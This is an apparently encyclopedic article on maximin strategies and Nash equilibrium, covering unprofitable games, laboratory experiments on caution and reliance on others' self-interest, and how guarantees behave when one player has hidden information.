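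Opting out is now the only maximin strategy, because any other strategy risks a small loss. Row's security level falls from 3/2 to 0, and Column's from 8/5 to 0, so two strictly cautious players both opt out and get nothing. The old equilibrium remains, with the same payoffs, because a player who opted out of it would get 0 instead of 3/2 or 8/5. Both opting out is a new equilibrium, but Column would opt out only if fairly sure that Row would too.

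Ismail concludes that players who liked the old maximin mixes should still use them, provided each knows the other is rational. Ismail's remedy, called maximin equilibrium, is to guard only against moves that would benefit the opponent. Ismail later introduced the optimin criterion, which also extends maximin beyond zero-sum games.

Payments that a player can't influence can also change that player's maximin strategy. Suppose a third party gives Row 1.1 points whenever Column plays right and takes 1.1 points from Row whenever Column plays left. Row's choice has no effect on this payment, so Row's best replies and the equilibrium stay the same. The payment averages zero against Column's equilibrium mix, so Row still gets 3/2 in equilibrium. But Row's maximin mix changes from playing *x* one time in four to playing it four times in five, which is also Row's equilibrium mix.

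Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that any equilibrium of a finite two-player game can be made to pay no more than the guarantee. The method adds to each player's payoffs amounts that depend only on the opponent's action, chosen so that the equilibrium payoffs stay the same and each player's security level equals their equilibrium payoff. These amounts don't change best replies, and therefore don't change equilibria, but they can change maximin strategies, so two games with the same incentives can differ greatly in how attractive the guarantee is.

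### When mutual caution pays more than equilibrium

In Harsanyi's game, each player gets the same payoff whether both play maximin or both play their equilibrium strategies. In Hargreaves Heap and Seven's three-by-three game, mentioned earlier, each player gets more when both play maximin (6.125) than in the only equilibrium (5.75).

| | Column: *x* | Column: *y* | Column: *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
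| **Row: *x*** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **Row: *y*** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **Row: *z*** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In equilibrium, each player uses *x*, *y* and *z* with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The maximin mix never uses *x*, which can pay 0, and plays *y* and *z* with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8. It earns 5.5 against *x* or *z* and 6.5 against *y*, so it averages 6.125 against an opponent using the same mix.

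Strictly speaking, this game isn't unprofitable, because the equilibrium payoff is a quarter of a point above the security level. To guarantee 5.75, Row would need a mix that earns the same against all three columns, but that would require playing *x* with probability −1/8, which is impossible. The most Row can guarantee is 5.5, by never playing *x*.

The comparison gives a counterexample to an evolutionary argument, associated with the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that people or firms who don't maximise will lose out to those who do. Suppose that a share *m* of a population always plays maximin, everyone else always plays the equilibrium mix, and pairs meet at random. Both types average 5.75 against equilibrium players. Against maximin players, a maximin player averages 6.125 and an equilibrium player 5.625. Maximin players therefore average 0.5*m* more overall, which is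 an advantage whenever *m* is above zero.

That result depends on which types are in the population. Someone who always plays *y* averages 7.625 against maximin players and would spread among them. Hargreaves Heap and Seven raise the same problem in another example and reply that a type that spreads doesn't necessarily harm the others. That holds here too, since a maximin player earns 6.5 against someone who always plays *y*, more than against another maximin player. But this shows only that maximin needn't leave its users worse off, not that it would survive competition.

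#### The number of actions

Mutual maximin can give both players higher payoffs than every equilibrium only if both have at least two actions and one has at least three. For every game size that meets this condition, the games where this happens include an open set in the space of possible payoffs. In any game from that set, mutual maximin still gives both players more than every equilibrium after any small enough change to the payoffs.

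The smallest possible case shows what the third action does.

| | Column: left | Column: middle | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, Row plays top and bottom with equal probability, and Column does the same with left and right. Row's expected payoff is 3/2 and Column's is 2. Column never gains from playing middle rather than left, but Row's maximin strategy still allows for it. This raises the probability of bottom in Row's maximin mix from 1/4 to 2/3, because bottom gives Row a higher payoff than top against middle. Column's maximin strategy is always to play left, and bottom against left gives both players 3. When both play their maximin strategies, each therefore averages 7/3, more than either gets in equilibrium.

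In a two-by-two game, symmetric or not, mutual maximin can't pay both players more than every equilibrium does. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is because the maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same. The general proof starts by supposing that mutual maximin does pay both players more. Every equilibrium pays each player at least their security level, so both must be earning more than that. Therefore, against Row's maximin strategy, one of Column's actions, say left, pays Row more than the security level, and the other, right, pays Row exactly that level. In the same way, against Column's maximin strategy, one of Row's actions, say top, pays Column more than the security level, and bottom pays exactly that level.

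Row's guarantee now depends only on the payoff against right. Row plays top at least some of the time, so top must be a best reply to right, or Row could raise the guarantee by playing it slightly less. By the same reasoning, left is a best reply to bottom. Now look at the cell where top meets left:

- If neither player wants to leave it, it is an equilibrium, and it pays both at least as much as mutual maximin.
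- If Row would rather play bottom, then bottom and left form an equilibrium, in which Row gets the most that is possible against left.
- If Column would rather play right, then top and right form an equilibrium, in which Column gets the most that is possible against top.

In each case, some equilibrium pays at least one player no less than mutual maximin does, which contradicts the starting assumption.

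#### How common such games are

The reverse ranking, in which an equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff than mutual maximin, can occur when each player has only two actions. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that there are equally many games of both kinds, since both classes are infinite sets of the same cardinality. This comparison is of little use to a player, because by the same measure a line one centimetre long has as many points as a line one kilometre long.

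Their count of a limited class of games is more useful. It covers all symmetric three-by-three games in which a player ranks the nine outcomes without ties, counts games that differ only in action labels as the same, and considers only pure strategies. Of the 60,480 games, 56,000 have at least one pure equilibrium. Mutual maximin gives both players more than every pure equilibrium in 1.83 per cent of these, while some pure equilibrium gives both more than mutual maximin in 54.25 per cent.

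Games with several equilibria make equilibrium play look better than it is, because players may fail to coordinate on one. Among the 20,160 games with exactly one pure equilibrium, mutual maximin and the equilibrium coincide in 72.72 per cent. The equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff in 23.42 per cent, and mutual maximin does so in 3.86 per cent. So when the two differ, the equilibrium gives higher payoffs about six times in seven if both players follow it, although the maximin strategy always has the better guarantee.

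The rarer ranking, in which two maximin players do better than two equilibrium players, also occurs in ordinary economic models. In one that Hargreaves Heap and Seven analyse, two rivals each divide their resources between arms and production, then split the total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each puts half their resources into arms and ends up with half of one player's initial resources. A maximin player prepares for an opponent who puts everything into arms and produces nothing. The only output to split would then be the maximin player's own, so it is worth producing more, and the player puts only about 41 per cent into arms. Two maximin players each end up with about 59 per cent of one player's initial resources.

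Maximin play can also be too cautious. When two firms choose how much to produce, a maximin firm assumes its rival will produce at full capacity. If that capacity is large enough, the firm produces less than in equilibrium, which raises the price. When both firms play this way, they earn more than in equilibrium if each one's capacity is between one and two times its equilibrium output without capacity limits. If capacity is more than twice that output, they earn less than in equilibrium, and if it is three times that output, they produce nothing.

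### How people play unprofitable games

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested Harsanyi's and Aumann's arguments in the laboratory with two three-by-three unprofitable games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game. Their relative success depended on the equilibrium strategy's risk, as Aumann's reasoning would suggest. The results support the theorists' doubts about equilibrium play, but not their expectation that players would choose maximin instead.

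The tension between the two strategies lasted throughout the experiment, even as players gained experience. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Learning in unprofitable games*. They studied mathematical models of learning and evolution in a class of three-by-three unprofitable games and found that neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy is a stable resting point. Depending on the game, play may settle at a mixed equilibrium, move away from it or circle around it indefinitely. If people learn similarly, playing more rounds may not necessarily bring them closer to either strategy.

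Experimenters normally have to infer a player's mixed strategy from a run of choices. In Noussair and Willinger's *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* (2011), participants instead chose the probabilities themselves, in a two-by-two unprofitable game with a single mixed equilibrium. Both the probabilities they chose and the resulting actions were far from the equilibrium and from maximin. Difficulty in producing random sequences is unlikely to explain this, since participants didn't have to produce any. Quantal response equilibrium predicted the average choices better. It assumes that players choose better-paying actions more often but not always, and expect the same imprecision from each other.

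*When are mixed equilibria relevant?* (2021) reports a later experiment that found more support for equilibrium. It used two games in which the equilibrium and maximin strategies are different mixes of all the available actions. The treatments varied whether participants could choose probabilities or only actions, whether time was continuous, and whether participants faced one random opponent or the population average. Equilibrium predicted behaviour better than maximin in every treatment, and did fairly well when participants played against the population average. In most treatments with a single random opponent, however, assuming that people choose all actions equally often predicted behaviour better than either.

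None of these experiments fully separates what people think of their opponents from what they think of the guarantee, because the opponents were other participants whose behaviour was uncertain. In *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) controlled the opponent's behaviour by having people play against a computer. One of their two games was the unprofitable game below.

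| | Column: gamble | Column: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: gamble** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player gambles half the time and expects 1 point, the same amount the safe action guarantees. Thirty students played 200 rounds, with each point worth 10 cents. They played in pairs for the first 23 rounds, then each unknowingly faced a computer that gambled at random half the time. Both actions then had an expected payoff of 1 point a round, so gambling added risk without any expected gain.

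Shachat and Swarthout tested the last 100 rounds and rejected the equilibrium prediction for 21 of the 30 students. Sixteen of them, six playing Row and ten playing Column, gambled significantly less than half the time. The guarantee did attract students when equilibrium paid no more, but few treated it as the only sensible choice, and some students playing Row gambled in up to 70 per cent of rounds.

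These counts probably overstate how many students had a settled preference. The tests assume that a student's choices in different rounds are independent, but Shachat and Swarthout rejected independence for 26 of the 60 students across their two games, usually because a student repeated the same action in long streaks. A student who plays in streaks could easily end up far from one half over 100 rounds without having a long-run preference. The experiment also can't show how much people would give up for a guarantee, because here they had to give up nothing.

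## Experiments on relying on another player's self-interest

Shachat and Swarthout's students gave up nothing by taking the guaranteed payoff. In a game that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 and Robert Rosenthal discussed at length in 1981, a player who takes the guaranteed payoff gives up a little, and only if the other player is sensible. Player A can take a safe payoff or rely on player B. If A relies on B, B chooses between an outcome that is good for both players and one that is worse for both.

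| | B: choose well | B: choose badly |
|---|---|---|
| **A: play safe** | 9.75, 3 | 9.75, 3 |
| **A: rely** | 10, 5 | 3, 4.75 |

Choosing well never lowers B's payoff, and it raises it by 0.25 if A has relied on B. If A trusts B to see this, A should rely on B and collect 10. Relying and choosing well is an equilibrium. Playing safe and choosing badly is also an equilibrium, because A's best reply to a bad choice is to play safe, and once A plays safe, B's choice doesn't affect either player's payoff. Selten objected to equilibria of this kind because they depend on B being ready to make a choice that would lower B's own payoff if A did rely on B. His stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires a best reply in every situation that could arise, so only the first equilibrium qualifies.

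Playing safe is A's only maximin strategy, with a security level of 9.75, so a cautious player and a trusting player act differently in this game. The trusting player makes an easier prediction than a hunter in the stag hunt, who must guess which equilibrium the other hunter has in mind. A needs only to believe that B will choose the option that pays B 25 cents more.

Rosenthal conjectured that people might refuse to bet on B choosing well, depending on how much they stood to gain and what they knew about B. If B chooses well with probability *q*, relying on B pays A an average of 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 7*q*. This is more than the safe payoff of 9.75 only when *q* is above 6.75/7, or 96.4 per cent. An A who cares only about the average payoff should therefore play safe if more than one B in 28 chooses badly.

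### How many people rely

Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, ran the game with these payoffs in dollars. Of the 35 As, 23 (66 per cent) played safe. Of the 12 Bs whose partners relied on them, 10 (83 per cent) chose well. The As who relied on B averaged $8.83, almost a dollar less than the safe payoff. Twelve Bs are too few to support a firm conclusion, however, because even if Bs in general chose well 96.4 per cent of the time, a group of twelve would include two or more bad choices about 7 per cent of the time.

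Beard and Beil also varied the payoffs. Beard, Beil and Mataga (2001), in *Reliant Behavior in the United States and Japan*, ran the game with Japanese students. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had 25 pairs of American students play each of three versions once, for smaller sums. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment*, collected most of the results below. The break-even column gives the share of Bs who must choose well for relying on them to pay more on average than playing safe.

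| Version | Break-even, % | As who played safe, % | Bs relied on who chose well, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beard and Beil:** basic game | 96.4 | 66 | 83 |
| Safe payoff of 9 | 85.7 | 65 | 100 |
| Safe payoff of 7 | 57.1 | 20 | 100 |
| B loses 2 by choosing badly | 96.4 | 47 | 100 |
| B loses 2, but gets 6 if A plays safe | 96.4 | 86 | 100 |
| All payoffs six times as large | 96.4 | 67 | 100 |
| **Beard and colleagues:** close to the basic game, in yen | 95.2 | 79 | 86 |
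| Lower safe payoff | 57.1 | 50 | 64 |
| **Goeree and Holt:** B loses 60 cents by choosing badly | 85.7 | 16 | 100 |
| B loses 2 cents | 85.7 | 52 | 75 |
| B loses 2 cents, A's payoffs five times as large | 85.7 | 80 | 80 |

Rosenthal was right that the stakes matter. When the safe payoff fell from 9.75 to 7, the share of A players who took it fell from 66 to 20 per cent. But a safe payoff of 9 left that share unchanged, so caution did not closely follow the break-even point. A players also considered B's reasons. They relied on B more often when a bad choice would cost B $2 instead of 25 cents. They relied on B least often when doing so took a dollar away from B, who might have wanted revenge, though no B treated this way took it.

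Across all versions of Beard and Beil's experiment, 97.8 per cent of the B players whom A relied on maximised their own payoff. Beard and Beil concluded that a person can believe that others maximise their own payoffs without being willing to depend on it.

In Goeree and Holt's experiments, when a bad choice cost B 60 cents, 84 per cent of As relied on B and no B let them down. When it cost B only 2 cents, a quarter of the Bs chose badly, and relying on B earned A an average of 72.5 cents, against a safe 80. When A's payoffs were multiplied by five and B's loss stayed at 2 cents, the share of As who chose the safe option rose to 80 per cent. That share did not change in Beard and Beil's experiment when all the payoffs, including B's loss, were multiplied by six. Larger sums may therefore make A more cautious when B still has little to lose from a bad choice, but not when B's loss grows in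 proportion.

The Japanese students were more cautious than the Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that a culture of mutual reliance explains Japan's economic success. The difference was clearest in the versions where relying on B earned more on average only if B chose well more than 57.1 per cent of the time. In these, half of the Japanese As and a fifth of the American As played safe. The Japanese As had some reason for caution, since only 64 per cent of the Bs they relied on chose well. Even so, relying on B earned about 1,120 yen on average, compared with 1,050 yen for playing safe.

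### What relying would have earned

In all of these experiments, when A moves first and plays safe, B never has to choose, so nobody learns whether A was right to play safe. Only Bs paired with a trusting A make a choice, and in several versions there are few of them.

In *Learning, Words and Actions*, Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn (2013) had both players choose in every round, with B's choice counting only if A relied. They recruited 180 people in Paris and split them into three conditions of 60. Everyone kept the same role for ten rounds, had a new partner each round, and was paid for one round drawn at random. The payoffs were those of the basic game, in euros.

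In the condition without extra information, A players relied on B 49 per cent of the time, and B players chose well 80.7 per cent of the time. An A who always relied could therefore expect 3 + 7 × 0.807, or €8.65, which is €1.10 less than the safe payoff. In rounds two to ten, the A players who relied averaged €8.85, so playing safe earned more on average. In 39 per cent of encounters, A played safe but would have earned more by relying, because B would have chosen well. A had no way to tell which encounters these were.

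As relied on Bs more often after the first round. Only 23 per cent did so in that round, compared with an average of 52 per cent in the other nine. Each player saw only their own payoff after a round, so an A who played safe learned nothing about the Bs, while one who relied on a B and won had a reason to try again. Bs' choices did not change with experience.

The B players' behaviour is puzzling. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn found in a companion experiment that dislike of unequal payoffs could not account for it, even though B ends up with half of what A gets. A bad choice cost B little, at most a quarter of a euro in a round that probably wouldn't count.

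#### Messages and past choices

In another condition, B sent A one of three ready-made, non-binding messages before each round. B could announce a good choice, announce a bad one, or say that it might be either. In theory these messages should carry no information. B earns more when A relies on B, whatever B then does, so every B has a reason to promise a good choice. Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a similar game. In the remaining condition, A saw every choice that the current B had made in earlier rounds.

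The last column of the table is the average payoff an A would get by relying on every B in that row. It is calculated with the same formula as before from the share of Bs who chose well.

| What A knew about B | B chose well, % | A relied, % | Average from always relying, € |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 80.7 | 49.0 | 8.65 |
| **B promised to choose well** | 90.3 | 72.2 | 9.32 |
| **B said it might be either** | 56.8 | 21.6 | 6.98 |
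| **B announced a bad choice** | 38.9 | 16.7 | 5.72 |
| **B had always chosen well** | 93.9 | 77.7 | 9.57 |
| **B had chosen badly at least once** | 68.9 | 32.0 | 7.82 |

Contrary to the theory, the promises did distinguish more reliable B players from less reliable ones, and A players made sensible use of them. Yet no row reaches the guaranteed €9.75, so even a B with a perfect record was not quite reliable enough to justify always relying. A players were selective, and did slightly better than they would have by always relying on such Bs. Those who relied on a B with a perfect record averaged €9.82 in rounds two to ten, 7 cents more than the guarantee.

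Neither condition made Bs behave better overall. They chose well 80 per cent of the time when they could send messages and 82 per cent when their record was visible. Information helped As tell Bs apart, but neither condition significantly raised the share of pairs that reached the good outcome.

### A partner who never errs

Player A may play safe because they doubt B or because they have not understood the game. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, separated these explanations by replacing B with a computer. The instructions stated in bold type that the computer chose well in every round. This removes strategic uncertainty, so any A who still plays safe must have another reason.

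One study compared human and computer partners in four games. In each game, player A earned €10 by relying on player B if B chose well. About 40 people played with the computer in each game, and 30 As played with human Bs.

| A's safe payoff | A's payoff if B errs | B's loss from erring | Human Bs who chose well, % | Average from relying on a human | Relied on a human, % | Relied on the computer, % |
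|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9.75** | 3.00 | 0.25 | 81 | 8.65 | 49 | 77 |
| **8.50** | 6.50 | 0.25 | 81 | 9.35 | 73 | 77 |
| **9.75** | 3.00 | 1.50 | 92 | 9.44 | 45 | 69 |
| **8.50** | 6.50 | 1.50 | 94 | 9.80 | 74 | 87 |

In the basic game, As made the cautious choice 51 per cent of the time against a human and 23 per cent of the time against the computer. Doubt about the partner thus accounts for about 28 points of the caution, a little over half, and the other 23 points have some other cause. The share of As who relied on their partner in all ten rounds was 10 per cent with a human and 50 per cent with the computer. Doubt explains a similar part of the caution in the last two games, but very little in the second, where the difference between human and computer partners was not statistically significant.

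The effect of doubt about the partner may be larger than the 28 points, because some As may have relied on people partly out of kindness. Relying on a human raises that person's pay, usually from €3 to €5 in the basic game, while nobody collects the computer's share.

The safe play that remains against the computer is harder to explain. A quarter of a euro may not be worth thinking about, but in the second game playing safe against the computer cost A €1.50, and As still did it 23 per cent of the time. Confusion or inattention is the likelier reason. Hanaki and colleagues point to eye-tracking research in which some players never looked at their opponent's payoffs. Someone who looks only at their own payoffs sees a possible 3 and a certain 9.75, and can prefer the 9.75 without thinking about what B will do.

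The As facing humans responded to their own payoffs but not to B's. They relied on B about three times in four when the risk was small and less than half the time when it was large. Raising B's loss from 0.25 to 1.50 made Bs noticeably more reliable, yet As relied on them no more than before. This conflicts with the American experiments, where B's incentives seemed to matter a good deal. The size of B's loss may explain the difference. A bad choice cost B 60 of 70 cents in Goeree and Holt's clearest case and two fifths of the payoff in Beard and Beil's, but only 15 per cent here.

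### Who relies on whom

In the second and third games in the table, participants also took a shortened version of Raven's test, a set of visual puzzles that measures reasoning with unfamiliar material. The top third of scorers relied on a human partner in 5.8 rounds out of ten and on the computer in 8.8, so most of their caution with humans came from doubt about the partner. The bottom third relied on the two about equally, in 5.0 and 5.4 rounds. The difference between the two groups' responses to playing a computer instead of a human is on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), so its size is uncertain.

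Against humans, test scores did not predict reliance. Someone who reasons well should rely on people in only one of the two games, so a higher score need not mean more reliance overall. Relying earned 9.35 in one game, where playing safe earned 8.50, and 9.44 in the other, where playing safe earned 9.75.

The 2016 study by Hanaki and colleagues also examined the Bs in the same sessions. Each extra correct answer on the 16 puzzles was associated with a chance of choosing well that was about 3 percentage points higher, so some of the bad choices that As feared were probably mistakes. A second test, of whether people check the first answer that occurs to them, added no explanatory power once the puzzle score was known, and the two tests together left most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

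That second test did better in *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), but only in games that take two steps of reasoning. In those games, before any feedback, high scorers made the equilibrium choice more often than low scorers, 66 per cent against 50. In games that take three steps, they made it less often, 20 per cent against 25. Equilibrium play in the longer games also depends on more reasoning by the opponent, so a good reasoner who doubts other people's reasoning may have reason to abandon it.

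A player may doubt another's rationality even when neither is limited in ability. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (2023) gives the example of two attorneys, Ann and Bob, who have often met on cases. Ann may have seen enough of Bob to doubt that he is rational, however well she can reason.

People can also trust another player on very little evidence. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to the target, which is two thirds of the average, wins £3. Nobody should expect the target to exceed 67, so nobody should guess above 67. That brings the target below 45, and repeating the reasoning leads to the only equilibrium, where everyone picks zero. But zero is a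 good guess only if the others also guess close to zero.

The students' average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The drop came mainly from people switching to zero, and disproportionately from the sixth of the sample whom Barak and Costa-Gomes had identified as strong strategic reasoners. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both models had actually picked 50, but zero still won, because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who both guess 50.

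### Opponents who are rational but hard to predict

In Selten's game, A only needs to believe that B is rational, because a rational B has only one sensible move once A has relied on B. In most games, knowing that an opponent is rational isn't enough to predict their move. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) asked how people act when they think an opponent is rational, and perhaps cleverer than they are, but cannot tell what that opponent will do.

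They compared two games. The smaller one, with the participant choosing the row, is easy to predict.

| | Other: A | Other: B | Other: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participant: *a*** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| **Participant: *b*** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **Participant: *c*** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

The other player has a dominant strategy, A, so a participant who trusts them to see this plays *c* and gets 12. In the larger game, the other player has no dominant strategy.

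| | Other: A | Other: B | Other: C | Other: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participant: *a*** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **Participant: *b*** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **Participant: *c*** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **Participant: *d*** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

Here every action of the other player is a best reply to something, so rationality alone rules out none of them. The usual models of step-by-step reasoning start from a player who chooses at random, then work out the best reply to that, the best reply to that reply, and so on. For the other player, the replies reached this way are always B or C. If B has probability *q* and C the rest, *a* has an expected payoff of 13 − *q* and *b* has one of 14*q*, and the better of the two never falls below 12.13. Anyone who can follow this reasoning should therefore value the larger game above 12, and so above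 the smaller one.

Someone who cannot follow the reasoning may fear that the other player will choose A, against which *a* pays nothing, and could well prefer the smaller game. But doubting the other player's rationality gives no reason for that preference, because against a player who picks at random, the best action averages 9 in the larger game and 7.67 in the smaller.

The experiment took place online in April 2020 with 235 students at the University of Toronto. They chose an action in each game, then chose between playing it and a series of sure amounts, from 8 to 14 Canadian dollars, which showed how much they valued each game. They did this once for an undergraduate opponent and once for a doctoral student in economics. Halevy and colleagues excluded participants whose answers made little or no sense under any belief, which left 161. In 52.8 per cent of the remaining choices, participants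 valued the smaller game at least as much as the larger. Among those who seemed confident that their opponent was rational, the figure was 64 per cent. The supplement to Halevy and colleagues' 2025 version covers all 235 participants and reports a similar result, with 258 of 470 choices favouring the smaller game.

Two control games of the smaller size, without a dominant strategy, suggest that a preference for small tables does not explain the result. Ties are a more serious concern. The sure amounts rose in steps of a quarter, so a participant whose beliefs matched the equilibrium of the larger game would value it at 12.13, which is hard to distinguish from 12. Since a tie counts in favour of the smaller game, some of the 52.8 per cent may have been able to predict the opponent.

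The opponent's credentials mattered less than one might expect. About 70 per cent of participants behaved as if they could predict both opponents or neither. Roughly 12 per cent behaved as if they could predict only the undergraduate, and 18 per cent only the doctoral student.

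## Guarantees when one player has hidden information

The security levels calculated so far are for players who learn nothing between making a plan and carrying it out. In many games a player learns something in between, such as the cards in their own hand. The guarantee then applies to the plan's average payoff over everything the player might learn, and it may no longer hold once the player has that information.

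### A coin that only Row sees

The following constructed example shows how this happens. A fair coin picks state A or state B. Row sees the coin and Column does not, and then both choose at the same time. The table gives Row's payoffs.

| | State A, left | State A, right | State B, left | State B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Risky** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row: Safe** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the coin falls, Row has four plans, with these average payoffs.

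| Plan | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky in both states** | 2 | 2 |
| **Risky in A, Safe in B** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Safe in A, Risky in B** | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Safe in both states** | 1 | 1 |

Playing Risky in both states gives Row an average of 2 whatever Column does, because any choice by Column that lowers Row's payoff in one state raises it by the same amount in the other. Mixing in the other plans can't guarantee more, since each averages 1.5 or less across Column's two choices. Row's security level is therefore 2.

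If the coin shows A, a cautious Row who then recalculates sees that Risky could give 0 points, while Safe guarantees 1. Mixing doesn't help, because playing Risky with probability *r* gives only 1 − *r* if Column plays right. So Row switches to Safe. If the coin shows B, the worst case is left instead of right, and Row again switches to Safe. Row gets 1 point in both states, half of what the original plan guaranteed.

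Row can foresee this before the coin lands. A player who never sees the coin can play Risky and keep the guarantee of 2, so a Row who will recalculate after seeing it should be willing to give up some payoff to avoid looking.

Row prepares for the worst case in each state, which is right in state A and left in state B. But Column makes a single choice without knowing the state, so Column cannot do the most damage in both.

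Under equilibrium reasoning, Row chooses Risky both before and after seeing the coin. If Column loses whatever Row gains, Column can play left and right with equal probability. Seeing the coin tells Row the state but doesn't change what Column does, so Risky still pays 2 on average in either state, while Safe pays 1. Column could also play left with any other probability between 1/4 and 3/4 in equilibrium, because Risky would still pay at least 1 in each state. Outside that range, Column would lose more than 2 on average. For example, if Column played right 90 per cent of the time, Row could play Safe in A and Risky in B, and average 2.3.

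After seeing A, however, Row does depend on what Column plays. The plan protected Row on average, even against someone who always plays right, because the 4 points in B made up for the 0 in A. Once Row knows the state is A, Row can no longer get those 4 points. Row will then prefer Risky only if Row believes that Column plays left more than one time in four.

### Aumann and Maschler's doubt

In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, Aumann and Maschler set out the reasoning that most game theorists then accepted. Maximin strategies are satisfactory in a zero-sum game given as a table, and any game given by its rules can be turned into a table. If the players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they once knew, they can carry out a mixed strategy by randomising separately at each decision. It seems to follow that players in such games should use their maximin strategies at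 every decision. Aumann and Maschler offered examples that they believed cast doubt on this conclusion.

*Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy* (Kono, 2013) describes a game with hidden information. Chance first picks one of two branches. Player 1 (Row) moves in only one of them, and player 2 (Column) chooses without knowing which branch chance picked or whether player 1 has moved. The numbers below are made up to fit this description. The two branches are equally likely, and Column loses whatever Row gains.

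| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Branch 1, Row: up** | 5 | 1 |
| **Branch 1, Row: down** | 1 | 5 |
| **Branch 2, Row has no move** | 0 | 2 |

If Row plays up with probability *u* in branch 1, Row's average over the whole game is ½(1 + 4*u*) when Column plays left and ½(5 − 4*u*) + 1 when Column plays right. These are equal when *u* is 3/4, which guarantees Row an average of 2. Column's best mix is to play left and right with equal probability, which gives Row the same average from up as from down.

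Once Row knows that branch 1 has occurred, the 3/4 mix looks worse than playing up half the time. The 3/4 mix gives Row 4 if Column plays left but only 2 if Column plays right, while playing up half the time gives 3 either way. Both mixes average 3 against Column's half-and-half mix, so Row seems to gain safety without lowering the average payoff, just as in an unprofitable game.

These numbers are close to those in Aumann and Maschler's example. Ismail gives a two-by-two game that is strategically equivalent to one of theirs. In its equilibrium, Row plays up 3/4 of the time and gets 3, while Row's maximin strategy, a half-and-half mix, guarantees 3. Row's payoffs in that game are the same as in branch 1 here, and Column's payoffs lead to the same best replies.

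The 3/4 is also odd because it depends on how likely branch 2 was, even though Row knows that branch 2 did not happen. If branch 1 had a probability of 0.8, Row would play up only 56 per cent of the time. The odds matter because Column cannot rule out branch 2 and would rather play left there. The more likely branch 2 is, the more often Row has to play up in branch 1 to make left less attractive. According to Kono, Aumann and Maschler thought it strange that an informed player's mix should depend on these odds, and wrote that in such conditions "the use of the equilibrium strategies does not seem reasonable".

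Switching to half and half can lower Row's payoff in the other branch. If Column expects the switch and always plays left, Row gets 3 in branch 1 and 0 in branch 2, an average of 1.5 instead of 2. But a Row who is already in branch 1 knows that the loss in branch 2 won't happen. So the best plan across both branches differs from what looks safest to Row once in branch 1.

Kono favors maximin, partly for a reason that Aumann and Maschler did not give. When Row learns that branch 1 has occurred, Row's payoffs change without Column knowing it. Because the new payoffs are not common knowledge, Kono holds that nobody may look for an equilibrium in them. Row can still recalculate a maximin strategy, which requires only Row's own payoffs. Kono is right about common knowledge, but Row can also predict Column's play, because Column's half-and-half mix comes from the game before chance moved and Column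 has learned nothing since.

#### The same problem for the player who knows less

The uninformed player can lose a guarantee too. Ponssard (1974) shows this with a small poker game in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*. Player 1 receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and either drops, for a payoff of 0, or raises. Player 2 does not see the card. After a raise, player 2 can either drop and lose 1, or call and lose 3 against a high card or win 2 against a low one.

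Player 1's optimal strategy is to raise on every high card and on two-thirds of low cards. Player 2's optimal strategy is to call one-third of raises. After a raise, the card is then high with probability 3/5, so player 2 loses an average of 1 whether they call or drop. But if player 1 raises only on high cards, player 2 loses an average of 5/3 per raise with this strategy, compared with 1 by always dropping.

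Dropping protects player 2 once player 1 has raised, but if player 2 always dropped, player 1 could raise on every card and win 1 every time. Before the deal, player 2's mix guarantees an average loss of at most 5/6 over the whole game. Ponssard concludes that at a given decision an optimal strategy may be only a best reply to the opponent's optimal strategy, without guaranteeing a payoff. The exceptions seem to be games like chess, where both players see everything that has happened.

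Ponssard then considers a smaller raise. By calling it, player 2 loses 2 against a high card and wins 1 against a low one. Player 1 never makes this raise in equilibrium, because player 2 would call often enough to make it unattractive. If player 1 makes it anyway, calling can no longer deter it. Player 2 would like to know whether the card is high, but judging that depends on how player 1 came to make the mistake, which Ponssard calls a matter of opinion. Equilibrium reasoning therefore has its own trouble after a move that it rules out.

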